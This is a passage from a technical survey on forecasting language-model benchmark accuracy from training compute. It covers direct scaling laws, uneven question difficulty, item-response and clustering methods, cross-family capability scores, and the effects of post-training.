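| 10²⁴ | 100% | 50% | 75% | 89% | 75% |
| 10²⁵ | 100% | 95% | 98% | 94% | 82% |

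Between 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOPs, accuracy on the easy half has already peaked and accuracy on the hard half has barely begun to rise, so overall accuracy rises by only 5 points. A developer whose largest run used 10²¹ FLOPs would forecast 81% accuracy at 10²³ FLOPs, but the actual accuracy would be 52%.

The direct law fits this benchmark poorly even with larger runs added, because its Gompertz curve has only one steep stretch and the benchmark has two. The law in the last column matches the scores at 10²⁰ and 10²⁴ but misses others by up to 15 points. A two-parameter logistic curve also has only one steep stretch, so it has the same problem. A BNSL with enough joins could follow the plateau, but only once the data included runs beyond it.

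With these slopes, the plateau disappears and the total has a single steep stretch if the midpoints of the two halves are less than about a factor of 7.5 apart in compute. Adding questions of intermediate difficulty can also remove the plateau. For example, with five equal groups of questions whose midpoints are spaced a factor of ten apart from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOPs, accuracy at those five budgets is 11%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 89%. A direct law through the first and third of these accuracies stays within about 2 points of the total up to 10²³ FLOPs but is 9 points too low at 10²⁴.

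When a benchmark's questions vary widely in difficulty, its overall accuracy also climbs more slowly than accuracy on any single question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on one scale of capability, gives each benchmark a sigmoid whose slope reflects how much its tasks vary in difficulty. Differences in this variation might help explain why the exponents in the Apple study differ so much between benchmarks, but the study doesn't test this. Krajewski and colleagues leave open how their law relates to question difficulty, but they say that the trend depends heavily on a benchmark's composition. They suggest splitting benchmarks by difficulty to find out when accuracy should be predictable.

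Uneven mixtures of difficulty are common. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of every question on 25 benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1. On ten of them, the questions would have to move by an average of at least 0.10 to be spread evenly. For the two-group benchmark above, the average would be 0.25.

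They also prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring questions, then in the worst case no amount of repeated testing will detect the improvement. A plateau may therefore mean that the benchmark has no questions at the difficulty where models are currently improving.

### Uneven progress within MMLU

Krajewski and colleagues used accuracy on each MMLU subject to predict overall MMLU accuracy and list R-squared for 55 subjects. It is above 0.9 for 39 of them, but some of the others are far lower:

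| MMLU subject | R-squared with overall MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sociology | 0.99 |
| High school psychology | 0.99 |
| High school physics | 0.70 |
| Formal logic | 0.50 |
| College chemistry | 0.40 |
| Global facts | 0.24 |
| Professional law | 0.00 |

Many of the weak predictors involve mathematics, physics or chemistry. This is probably because most of the models were still near chance on these subjects, so their scores were mostly noise. Some subjects also have only 100 questions, so their scores have a standard error of more than 4 points. But US foreign policy also has only 100 questions, and its R-squared is 0.97.

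The R-squared of 0.0000 printed for professional law looks more like a failed curve fit than a sign that the subject is unrelated to the rest of MMLU. Professional law is MMLU's largest subject, with more than a tenth of the questions, so it directly affects the overall score. Even pure noise would usually give an R-squared of about 0.01 across 100 models.

Scores on different parts of a benchmark can move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each model by the probability it assigned to the correct option. As compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, dipped and rose again. The early trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score stayed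 flat until both groups improved.

One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow". On average, small models gave 29% probability to the option that would be right without the negation and 18% to the correct one. A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the word "doesn't" can do worse than one that guesses at random.

Part of the mirrored pattern may come from how the questions were sorted, though. Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the average score of the smaller models, and the same models supply the early part of each curve. If these models shared the same biases and became more confident with size, without learning anything, the questions on which their biases happened to be right would look easy and their scores would rise, while the other questions would look hard and their scores would fall.

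They also used the groups for forecasting. They fitted separate polynomials to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, averaged the two curves and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU and two other tests, this method predicted the rise better than a sigmoid did. But they had located the start of the rise by hand, partly from the larger models' results, which a developer making a real forecast wouldn't have.

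### A clean trend on 18 tasks out of 46

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho asked how often accuracy follows a simple trend at all. They reused the results of Gadre and colleagues on 46 tasks and plotted task performance against validation loss. A task counted as predictable if performance was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as

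y = a × e^(cx) + b

where y is performance and x is the validation measure. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the other 28, performance got worse as loss fell, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or made a sudden jump. The team gives no numerical cut-off between these categories, so the 39% depends partly on judgement.

It also differs from the share of tasks that a smooth curve can describe, because the team counted tasks with a sudden jump as irregular even though a sigmoid describes them better than a straight line. The direct law is S-shaped too, so it might fit some of them.

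Small changes in the experimental setup altered the trends. When the team measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another large text collection, followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When it measured loss on program code instead, the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training set looked better. RedPajama contains code, which probably lowers its models' loss on code without helping them much with conversation.

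The team then compared the results on ten tasks with those from a second family of models, DataDecide, whose models have up to 1 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first set of results but followed a clean curve in the second, where each question had more answer options. BoolQ showed a trend in the first set but none in the second, because the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of loss. The lack of a trend can therefore be due to the choice of models as much as the task. The team left out Social IQa because the evaluation software used for the first set had the wrong answer key.

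All of this tests the link from loss to accuracy, the second stage of a two-stage method. Lourie, Hu and Cho did not fit accuracy to compute, so their result doesn't by itself refute a direct law. A direct law fitted to one recipe doesn't use validation loss, so changing the validation text can't affect it. It would still fail on some of the irregular tasks. Within one recipe, loss falls steadily as compute rises, so if accuracy on a task drops as loss falls, it also drops as compute rises, which the direct law can't describe.

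### Grouping questions that scale alike

One response is to give each group of questions its own curve. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, developed this method at ByteDance and presented it at ICLR in 2026. They trained nine models with 122 million to 70 billion parameters and used the eight smaller ones to forecast the largest:

1. Each small model answers every question 100 times. A question's pass rates, listed in order of model size, describe how it scales.
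2. A clustering algorithm groups questions with similar lists and sets aside those that fit no group.
3. Each group gets its own curve. Groups whose curves hardly rise or have an implausibly low ceiling are dropped.
4. The remaining curves give a forecast for the predictable questions, and a smooth function converts it to a score for the whole benchmark.

The formula for each group is

Q = g + (1 − g) × e^(−a/C^b − c)

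which is the direct law with a ceiling and a fitted chance level g. The team derives it from a loss curve and an exponential link, the combination described earlier. The link holds here because a model that samples its answers gives the correct one with probability e^(−L), where L is the loss on that answer.

The derivation also shows why the questions in a group should be similar. As with OpenAI's average of log pass rates, the mean loss μ doesn't determine average accuracy when questions differ in difficulty. If σ² is the variance of the loss between questions, then for small variances

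average of e^(−L) ≈ e^(−μ) × (1 + σ²/2)

For two questions with pass rates of 90% and 10%, e^(−μ) is 30%, the corrected value is 48% and the true average is 50%. The paper gives the correction as adding σ²/(2μ), which would produce 80%. This error doesn't affect the method, because the team fits the curves to data and uses the theorem only to justify grouping similar questions.

The table gives errors for the 70-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks, including GSM8K, TriviaQA and the mathematics test MATH.

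| Method | Mean error (points) | Largest error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped questions | 1.55 | 2.68 |
| One exponential curve per benchmark | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| BNSL | 5.17 | 13.05 |
| Two-stage, through loss | 5.29 | 9.39 |

Grouping halves the error of the single exponential curve, which is the method closest to the direct law. But the improvement depends on the clustering algorithm. With four alternative algorithms, the mean error ranges from 2.5 to 3.4 points, and some are no better than a single curve. The team compared the algorithms on the same 70-billion-parameter model that it was forecasting, so testing them on a second large model would show whether its preferred algorithm is better in general or only suited this one. The team also tried its groups on a mixture-of-experts model, where the mean error was 3.11 points, compared with 3.95 for a single curve.

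Removing the ceiling term c raised the error on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 0.5 to 4.1 points. The method also discards the most questions on BBH, keeping only 53% in the predictable set, compared with 94% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The final conversion has to account for the discarded questions, and the team calibrates it with existing models such as Qwen2-72B. That calibration would be much less certain for a benchmark that no existing model does well on.

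### Estimating difficulty and ability together

*Item Response Scaling Laws* goes further and gives every question its own curve. It borrows item response theory, which designers of human exams use to separate a test taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. A model's ability rises in a straight line with log compute, and accuracy is

Q(C) = average over questions of σ(dⱼ × (a × ln C + b − zⱼ))

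Here σ is the logistic function, zⱼ is the difficulty of question j, and dⱼ sets how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The formula extends the two-group example by treating each question as its own group.

The formula has thousands of constants, but a developer can estimate all the difficulties from earlier models' results and then fit only a and b for a new recipe. The benchmark determines the shape of the resulting two-parameter curve. On the two-group benchmark, this curve would predict the plateau from runs of up to 10²¹ FLOPs, as long as the developer already knew how much harder the hard half was.

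The team tested this on 6,612 DataDecide checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They estimated question difficulties from models trained on five data mixtures, then used only 50 questions per benchmark to test models trained on the other 20 mixtures. They fitted the probability that models assigned to the correct option, rather than whether each answer was right or wrong. Abilities estimated from the easy questions also predicted the curves for the hard ones, and ability on ARC-Easy predicted the curve for ARC-Challenge.

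The team mainly tested whether the forecasts ranked pairs of data mixtures correctly at 1 billion parameters. The method matched the best traditional forecasts on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU and beat them on four other benchmarks. It found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or Winogrande. The team attributes this to the uniformity of those benchmarks' questions, since 50 questions of similar difficulty give little information about small differences in ability. Similar questions are an advantage for a single curve, and accuracy in the Apple runs follows a clear trend on HellaSwag and Winogrande over a much wider range of compute.

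Ranking small models is a different task from forecasting a large model's score, so there is little evidence yet that the method would forecast better than a direct law. The method also needs earlier models that can answer at least some of the hard questions, because a question that every model fails could be slightly or far too hard.

### Learning the curve from other training runs

The third response uses a neural network instead of a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a 19.5-million-parameter network, called NeuNeu, to continue accuracy curves. It learns from 9,504 curves, which come from 144 DataDecide training runs tested on 66 tasks. For a new run, NeuNeu predicts accuracy at a later point from the accuracies measured so far and the language model's probabilities for 256,000 pieces of validation text.

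Given the first 20% of a training run, NeuNeu predicted the remaining accuracies with a mean absolute error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws based on validation loss. The logistic laws used the true future loss, but they were fitted to other training runs and didn't use the new run's early accuracies. Some of NeuNeu's advantage therefore comes from using those accuracies.

A version of the network that received no losses supports this. The 66 tasks appear to be nine benchmarks plus the 57 subjects of MMLU. Weighting the published errors by these task counts gives an average error of 1.99 points for NeuNeu and 3.57 for the logistic laws, almost exactly the reported averages. The network without losses averages 2.11 under the same weighting, so past accuracies account for most of the improvement over the logistic laws. The token probabilities help more on some benchmarks,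 such as HellaSwag, where they reduce the error from 0.9 to 0.5 points.

These forecasts, like those of Patel and colleagues, extend a single training run rather than predict a larger model's performance from smaller models. A developer could use them to decide whether to stop a run early.

### When two constants are enough

A two-parameter curve is a reasonable choice when the questions are similar in difficulty or spread fairly evenly across difficulty levels, the small models are already improving on the benchmark, and the planned run doesn't use far more compute than they did. It is risky when the small models still can't answer a large share of the questions, and a good fit to average accuracy doesn't rule that out.

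Pass rates on individual questions are more informative than overall accuracy. On the two-group benchmark at 10²¹ FLOPs, a model solves half the questions 95% of the time and the other half almost never, so no questions have intermediate pass rates that are about to rise. On the five-group benchmark at 10²² FLOPs, overall accuracy is about the same, but the groups have pass rates of 99.8%, 95%, 50%, 5% and 0.2%. The next gains there will come mostly from the groups at 50% and 5%.

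A developer can also sort the questions into an easy half and a hard half, fit the direct law to each, and compare the average of the two forecasts with the forecast from a single curve. The developer should use one set of training runs to sort the questions and another to fit the curves, to avoid the sorting problem in Wu and Lo's study. If the average is close enough to the single-curve forecast for the decision at hand, the single curve is good enough. If accuracy on the hard half is still at chance, that half can't be fitted, and the developer knows that the single-curve forecast is a guess for about half the benchmark.

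Splitting further means fitting each curve to fewer questions and noisier scores. A curve with more constants doesn't necessarily forecast better. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the BNSL's forecast of the BBH score was off by 13 points, while the single exponential curve's was off by 0.6.

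## When models differ in data, recipe or family

Most of the forecasts so far extend one recipe to a larger compute budget. Developers also want to compare their models with other people's, or to learn from public models they didn't train. Training compute alone is a poor guide for either purpose.

### What a FLOP buys in different families

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 public base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families. A family is a series of models of different sizes, such as Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B. They combined each model's eight scores into a general capability score, roughly a weighted average. Within a family, this score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but each family has its own line.

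The table gives values calculated from four of the published lines. The score has no natural unit, so only the differences matter.

| Family | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Score at 10²³ FLOPs | Score at 4 × 10²³ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Falcon | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.03 |

On these lines, Qwen1.5 needs only about 3 × 10²² FLOPs to match Llama-2 at 10²³, about a third as much compute. This ratio changes with the compute budget because the slopes differ. Falcon is ahead of Llama-2 below about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs and behind it above that.

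If better data always had the same effect as multiplying compute by m, the direct law would become −ln Q' = A/(m × C)^α, with the exponent unchanged. Apart from noise, a developer who switched to the better data could then find m from a single run. If the exponent changes too, the developer needs at least two runs at well-separated compute budgets.

The lines don't show why the families differ, since data, architecture and token-to-parameter ratio all vary at once. A model's age also matters because, as the research group Epoch AI points out, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. A curve fitted to older models will therefore tend to underestimate new ones.

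### Whether loss compares them better

A model's loss already reflects how efficiently it learned, so it might put different recipes on one scale. *LLMs on the Line* tests this with more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one part of the training at a time. It relates the loss on general text, Lₓ, to the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, L_y:

L_y = E_y + K × (Lₓ − Eₓ)^κ

This formula follows if both losses are power laws in compute, Lₓ = Eₓ + a/C^γ and L_y = E_y + b/C^δ. Solving the first for C and substituting into the second gives the formula, with κ = δ/γ and K = b/a^κ.

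Because the curve doesn't include compute, a change that only makes a model learn faster moves it along the same curve, while a change in what it learns can put it on a different one. Changing the depth, width, learning rate, learning-rate schedule or length of the training texts left the models on the same curve. Even replacing the Llama transformer with Mamba, which reads text by updating a running internal state, made little difference. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially.

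Loss on general text is thus a reasonable way to compare models trained on the same data, even if one used its compute much more efficiently. It can be very unreliable for comparing models trained on different datasets. The table shows two Llama models with 417 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. Lower losses are better.

| Loss on | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on C4 |
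|---|---|---|
| General text (average of five datasets) | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| MMLU answers | 2.24 | 5.33 |
| ARC-Easy answers | 5.73 | 6.25 |
| HellaSwag answers | 3.02 | 2.95 |
| PIQA answers | 3.96 | 3.76 |

The two models have the same compute and the same average loss on general text, so neither could have predicted the gap on MMLU. The C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA, so no single correction for data quality would work on every benchmark. The Apple team's C4 models, which stayed at chance on mathematics and code, are a more extreme case.

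The models are small, and their losses don't translate directly into accuracy. For example, the formula described Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge well even though Mamba never scored above chance. The list of harmless changes may also be incomplete. The paper cites a 2024 study by Saunshi and colleagues in which adding layers gradually during training changed how perplexity translated into accuracy.

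### Equal loss, different results

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on the same data to the same loss can differ in how well they adapt to new tasks. They trained models to fill in hidden words in artificial text. Because they knew the random process that produced the text, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models to nearly that level. They then tested how well each model adapted to a new task, either by training it further or by training a simple classifier on its internal representations.

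Models with nearly the same loss differed in three ways:

- Accuracy on the new task kept improving after the loss had stopped falling.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones.
- Ordinary models did better than models trained with an extra objective designed to make them adapt badly.

The models that adapted best were those whose loss changed least when their parameters moved slightly. The team proved that, when the loss is near its lowest possible value, the usual training algorithm tends to drift towards such models.

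The second result need not conflict with *LLMs on the Line*, where model size hardly mattered, because the two studies measure different things. Two models that give the same probabilities to every text must get the same score on any benchmark scored from those probabilities. They can still differ internally, and this shows up when someone trains them further or builds a classifier on their representations. The second result is therefore more of a warning about later training than about scoring base models.

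It is also unclear how much of this applies to ordinary pretraining. The largest of these models had 730 million parameters, and the differences were clearest near the irreducible loss. Models in practice are usually well above it. In the earlier FineWeb example, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens was 0.63 above the irreducible loss.

Among public models that have already had further training, loss on general text is a poor predictor of benchmark rank. In the ranking test by Patel and colleagues, which covered six model families, the rank correlation between this loss and scores was only 0.25 on GPQA, HMMT (a mathematics competition) and USACO (a programming competition). The highest correlation was 0.54, on SuperGPQA.

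The same team had more success comparing datasets. They used existing DataDecide models with 4 to 90 million parameters, trained on 25 different datasets, to predict which datasets would produce better 1-billion-parameter models. Their best token-level proxy chose the better of two datasets more than 85% of the time, using about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. Ranking datasets by small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. The comparison favours the proxy because it was the best of 80 proxies.

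### Capability scores in place of compute

Ruan and colleagues used their capability scores to fit one curve to many families. Their method has two formulas:

S = θ × log C + ν

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β × S + α)))

S is the capability score. In practice there are three scores, which emphasize general ability, reasoning and programming and together account for about 97% of the variation across the eight benchmarks. Each family has its own θ and ν, but all families share α and β. For a single family, combining the formulas gives a sigmoid in log compute. Owen had fitted such sigmoids directly in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024).

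To test the method, the team fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs) and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The table compares its errors with those of a single sigmoid in compute shared by all families, on four tasks that earlier researchers had considered hard to predict from small models. Errors are root-mean-square, in percentage points, calculated from the published squared errors. For the two arithmetic tasks, the team cut the compute limit to a quarter of that value and left GSM8K out of the capability scores.

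| Task | Training compute | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Capability scores clearly work better across families, but they had the big advantage of using each large model's results on other benchmarks, which exist only once someone has trained and tested the model. A developer planning a run has only the compute, so they would first have to forecast S from their own family's line, which adds another source of error. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws don't carry over directly to pretraining decisions.

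The comparison also doesn't show that compute is a bad predictor within a family, because the compute baseline used the same constants for every family. The table of four families shows that this is unrealistic.

The method is most useful when a benchmark is expensive to run or a developer keeps a model's compute secret. The team predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a test of models that carry out multi-step tasks, from weaker models. The error was about 1.5 points, though only these two models were held out. The team published its fitted formulas in May 2024 and later found that they accurately predicted the scores of 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

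### The best score at a given budget

Another way to deal with differences between recipes is to forecast what the best of them achieve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this for models that have had further training. They estimated the score that only 2% of such models exceed, as a function of the compute used to pretrain the base model:

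Q₉₈ = y₀ + h / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀ C)))

Here y₀ is the score at very low compute and y₀ + h is the highest score the curve allows. The team fitted the curve with the pinball loss rather than least squares, which would put it through the middle of the scores. The pinball loss adds 0.98 for each point by which a model scores above the curve and 0.02 for each point below it. A model 1 point above the curve therefore adds as much to the loss as one 49 points below, which pushes the curve up until about 2% of the models are above it.

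The study used about 5,000 existing leaderboard results and new test results for more than 2,000 other models. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the curve gives 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 70% on BBH, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on the hardest level of MATH and 42% on GPQA.

To check whether the curve holds for newer models, the team fitted it to leaderboard models from one period and tested it on models from the next. They did this three times. The pinball loss on the newer models was about 21% lower than for a constant limit that ignores compute. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The pinball loss is better evidence than this share because it penalises a limit that is too high. A limit of 100% accuracy would have every model below it, which is also within 2 points of 98%.

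In these tests, the team compared models only where the two periods' compute ranges overlapped, so the results show how well the curve applies to newer recipes, not how well it extrapolates to larger budgets.

The curve for MATH went out of date quickly. Using a second formula, based on model size and date, the team estimated that the limit for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH between the earliest and latest models, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The estimate of 54% on MATH at 10²⁴ FLOPs combines models from different dates. A 13-billion-parameter model reaches that budget with 12.8 trillion training tokens, so the estimate is probably far too low for current methods.

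A developer can check a forecast against the curve of the best scores that public models reach at each level of compute. If a direct law puts the next model well above the curve, the developer needs a good reason to believe the forecast. A forecast below the curve is harder to judge, because most recipes fall short of it. Base models are already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval, so much of the score on those two benchmarks depends on training after the main run.

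### Training after the main run

The compute for later training isn't always comparable with pretraining compute. In *Trajectory Soup*, mid-training starts from a model that has already seen 30 trillion tokens, and C includes only the compute used after that point. Each token takes 36.7 billion operations, nearly five times the usual estimate of 6 × N, where N is the 1.3 billion parameters the model uses per token. The difference is probably due to the very long training texts, up to 262,144 tokens each.

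The paper fits average accuracy, in percent, directly to this compute:

Q = 67.23 − 1.34 × (C/C₀)^(−0.455)

C₀ is the compute for the first 25 billion tokens. The fit uses 17 checkpoints, up to 425 billion tokens, and has an R-squared of only 0.59. The run continued to 600 billion tokens, but the later checkpoints tended to score lower, and the team left them out of the fit. A curve of this form can only rise, so it can't predict that further training will lower scores.

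Averaging the parameters of checkpoints from several parallel runs gave higher scores and a much smoother curve, with an R-squared of 0.965 over ten points. Some of that smoothness comes from the averaging, which removes noise from individual checkpoints.

The team then gave five of these models the same instruction tuning. The first pair of columns shows average scores and the second pair shows code scores. The test suites differed before and after tuning, so only the models' rankings can be compared.

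| Model | Average before | Average after | Code before | Code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from one run | 68.55 | 61.11 | 65.36 | 46.58 |
| Final checkpoints of several runs, same budget | 68.43 | 61.05 | 64.74 | 47.59 |
| Final checkpoints of several runs, larger budget | 68.67 | 61.23 | 65.78 | 46.76 |
| Best checkpoints of several runs, same budget | 68.72 | 61.39 | 65.07 | 48.33 |
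| Best checkpoints of several runs, larger budget | 68.96 | 61.52 | 66.19 | 47.50 |

The five models rank in the same order by average score before and after tuning. On code, however, the two models with the lowest scores before tuning had the highest scores afterwards. The gaps are small enough that this could be noise, but a developer who chose the model with the best code score before tuning would have had the third best afterwards.

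Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can have a much larger effect. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan was responding to Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which proposed using perplexity, the exponential of the loss, to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Kaplan objected that each lab measures perplexity on its own private code, and that labs facing a limit on pretraining would do more reinforcement learning.

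A developer can forecast scores after later training by giving the small models the same training and fitting the curve to their results. Ruan and colleagues did something similar for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its working before it answers. They fitted one curve to GSM8K scores without this prompting and another to scores with it. At the capability of a Llama-2 model trained with 10²³ FLOPs, the curves give 7% without it and 19% with it, a gain of 12 points. At 10²⁴ FLOPs they give 18% and 64%, so a developer who added 12 points to the first curve would get a forecast 34 points below the second.
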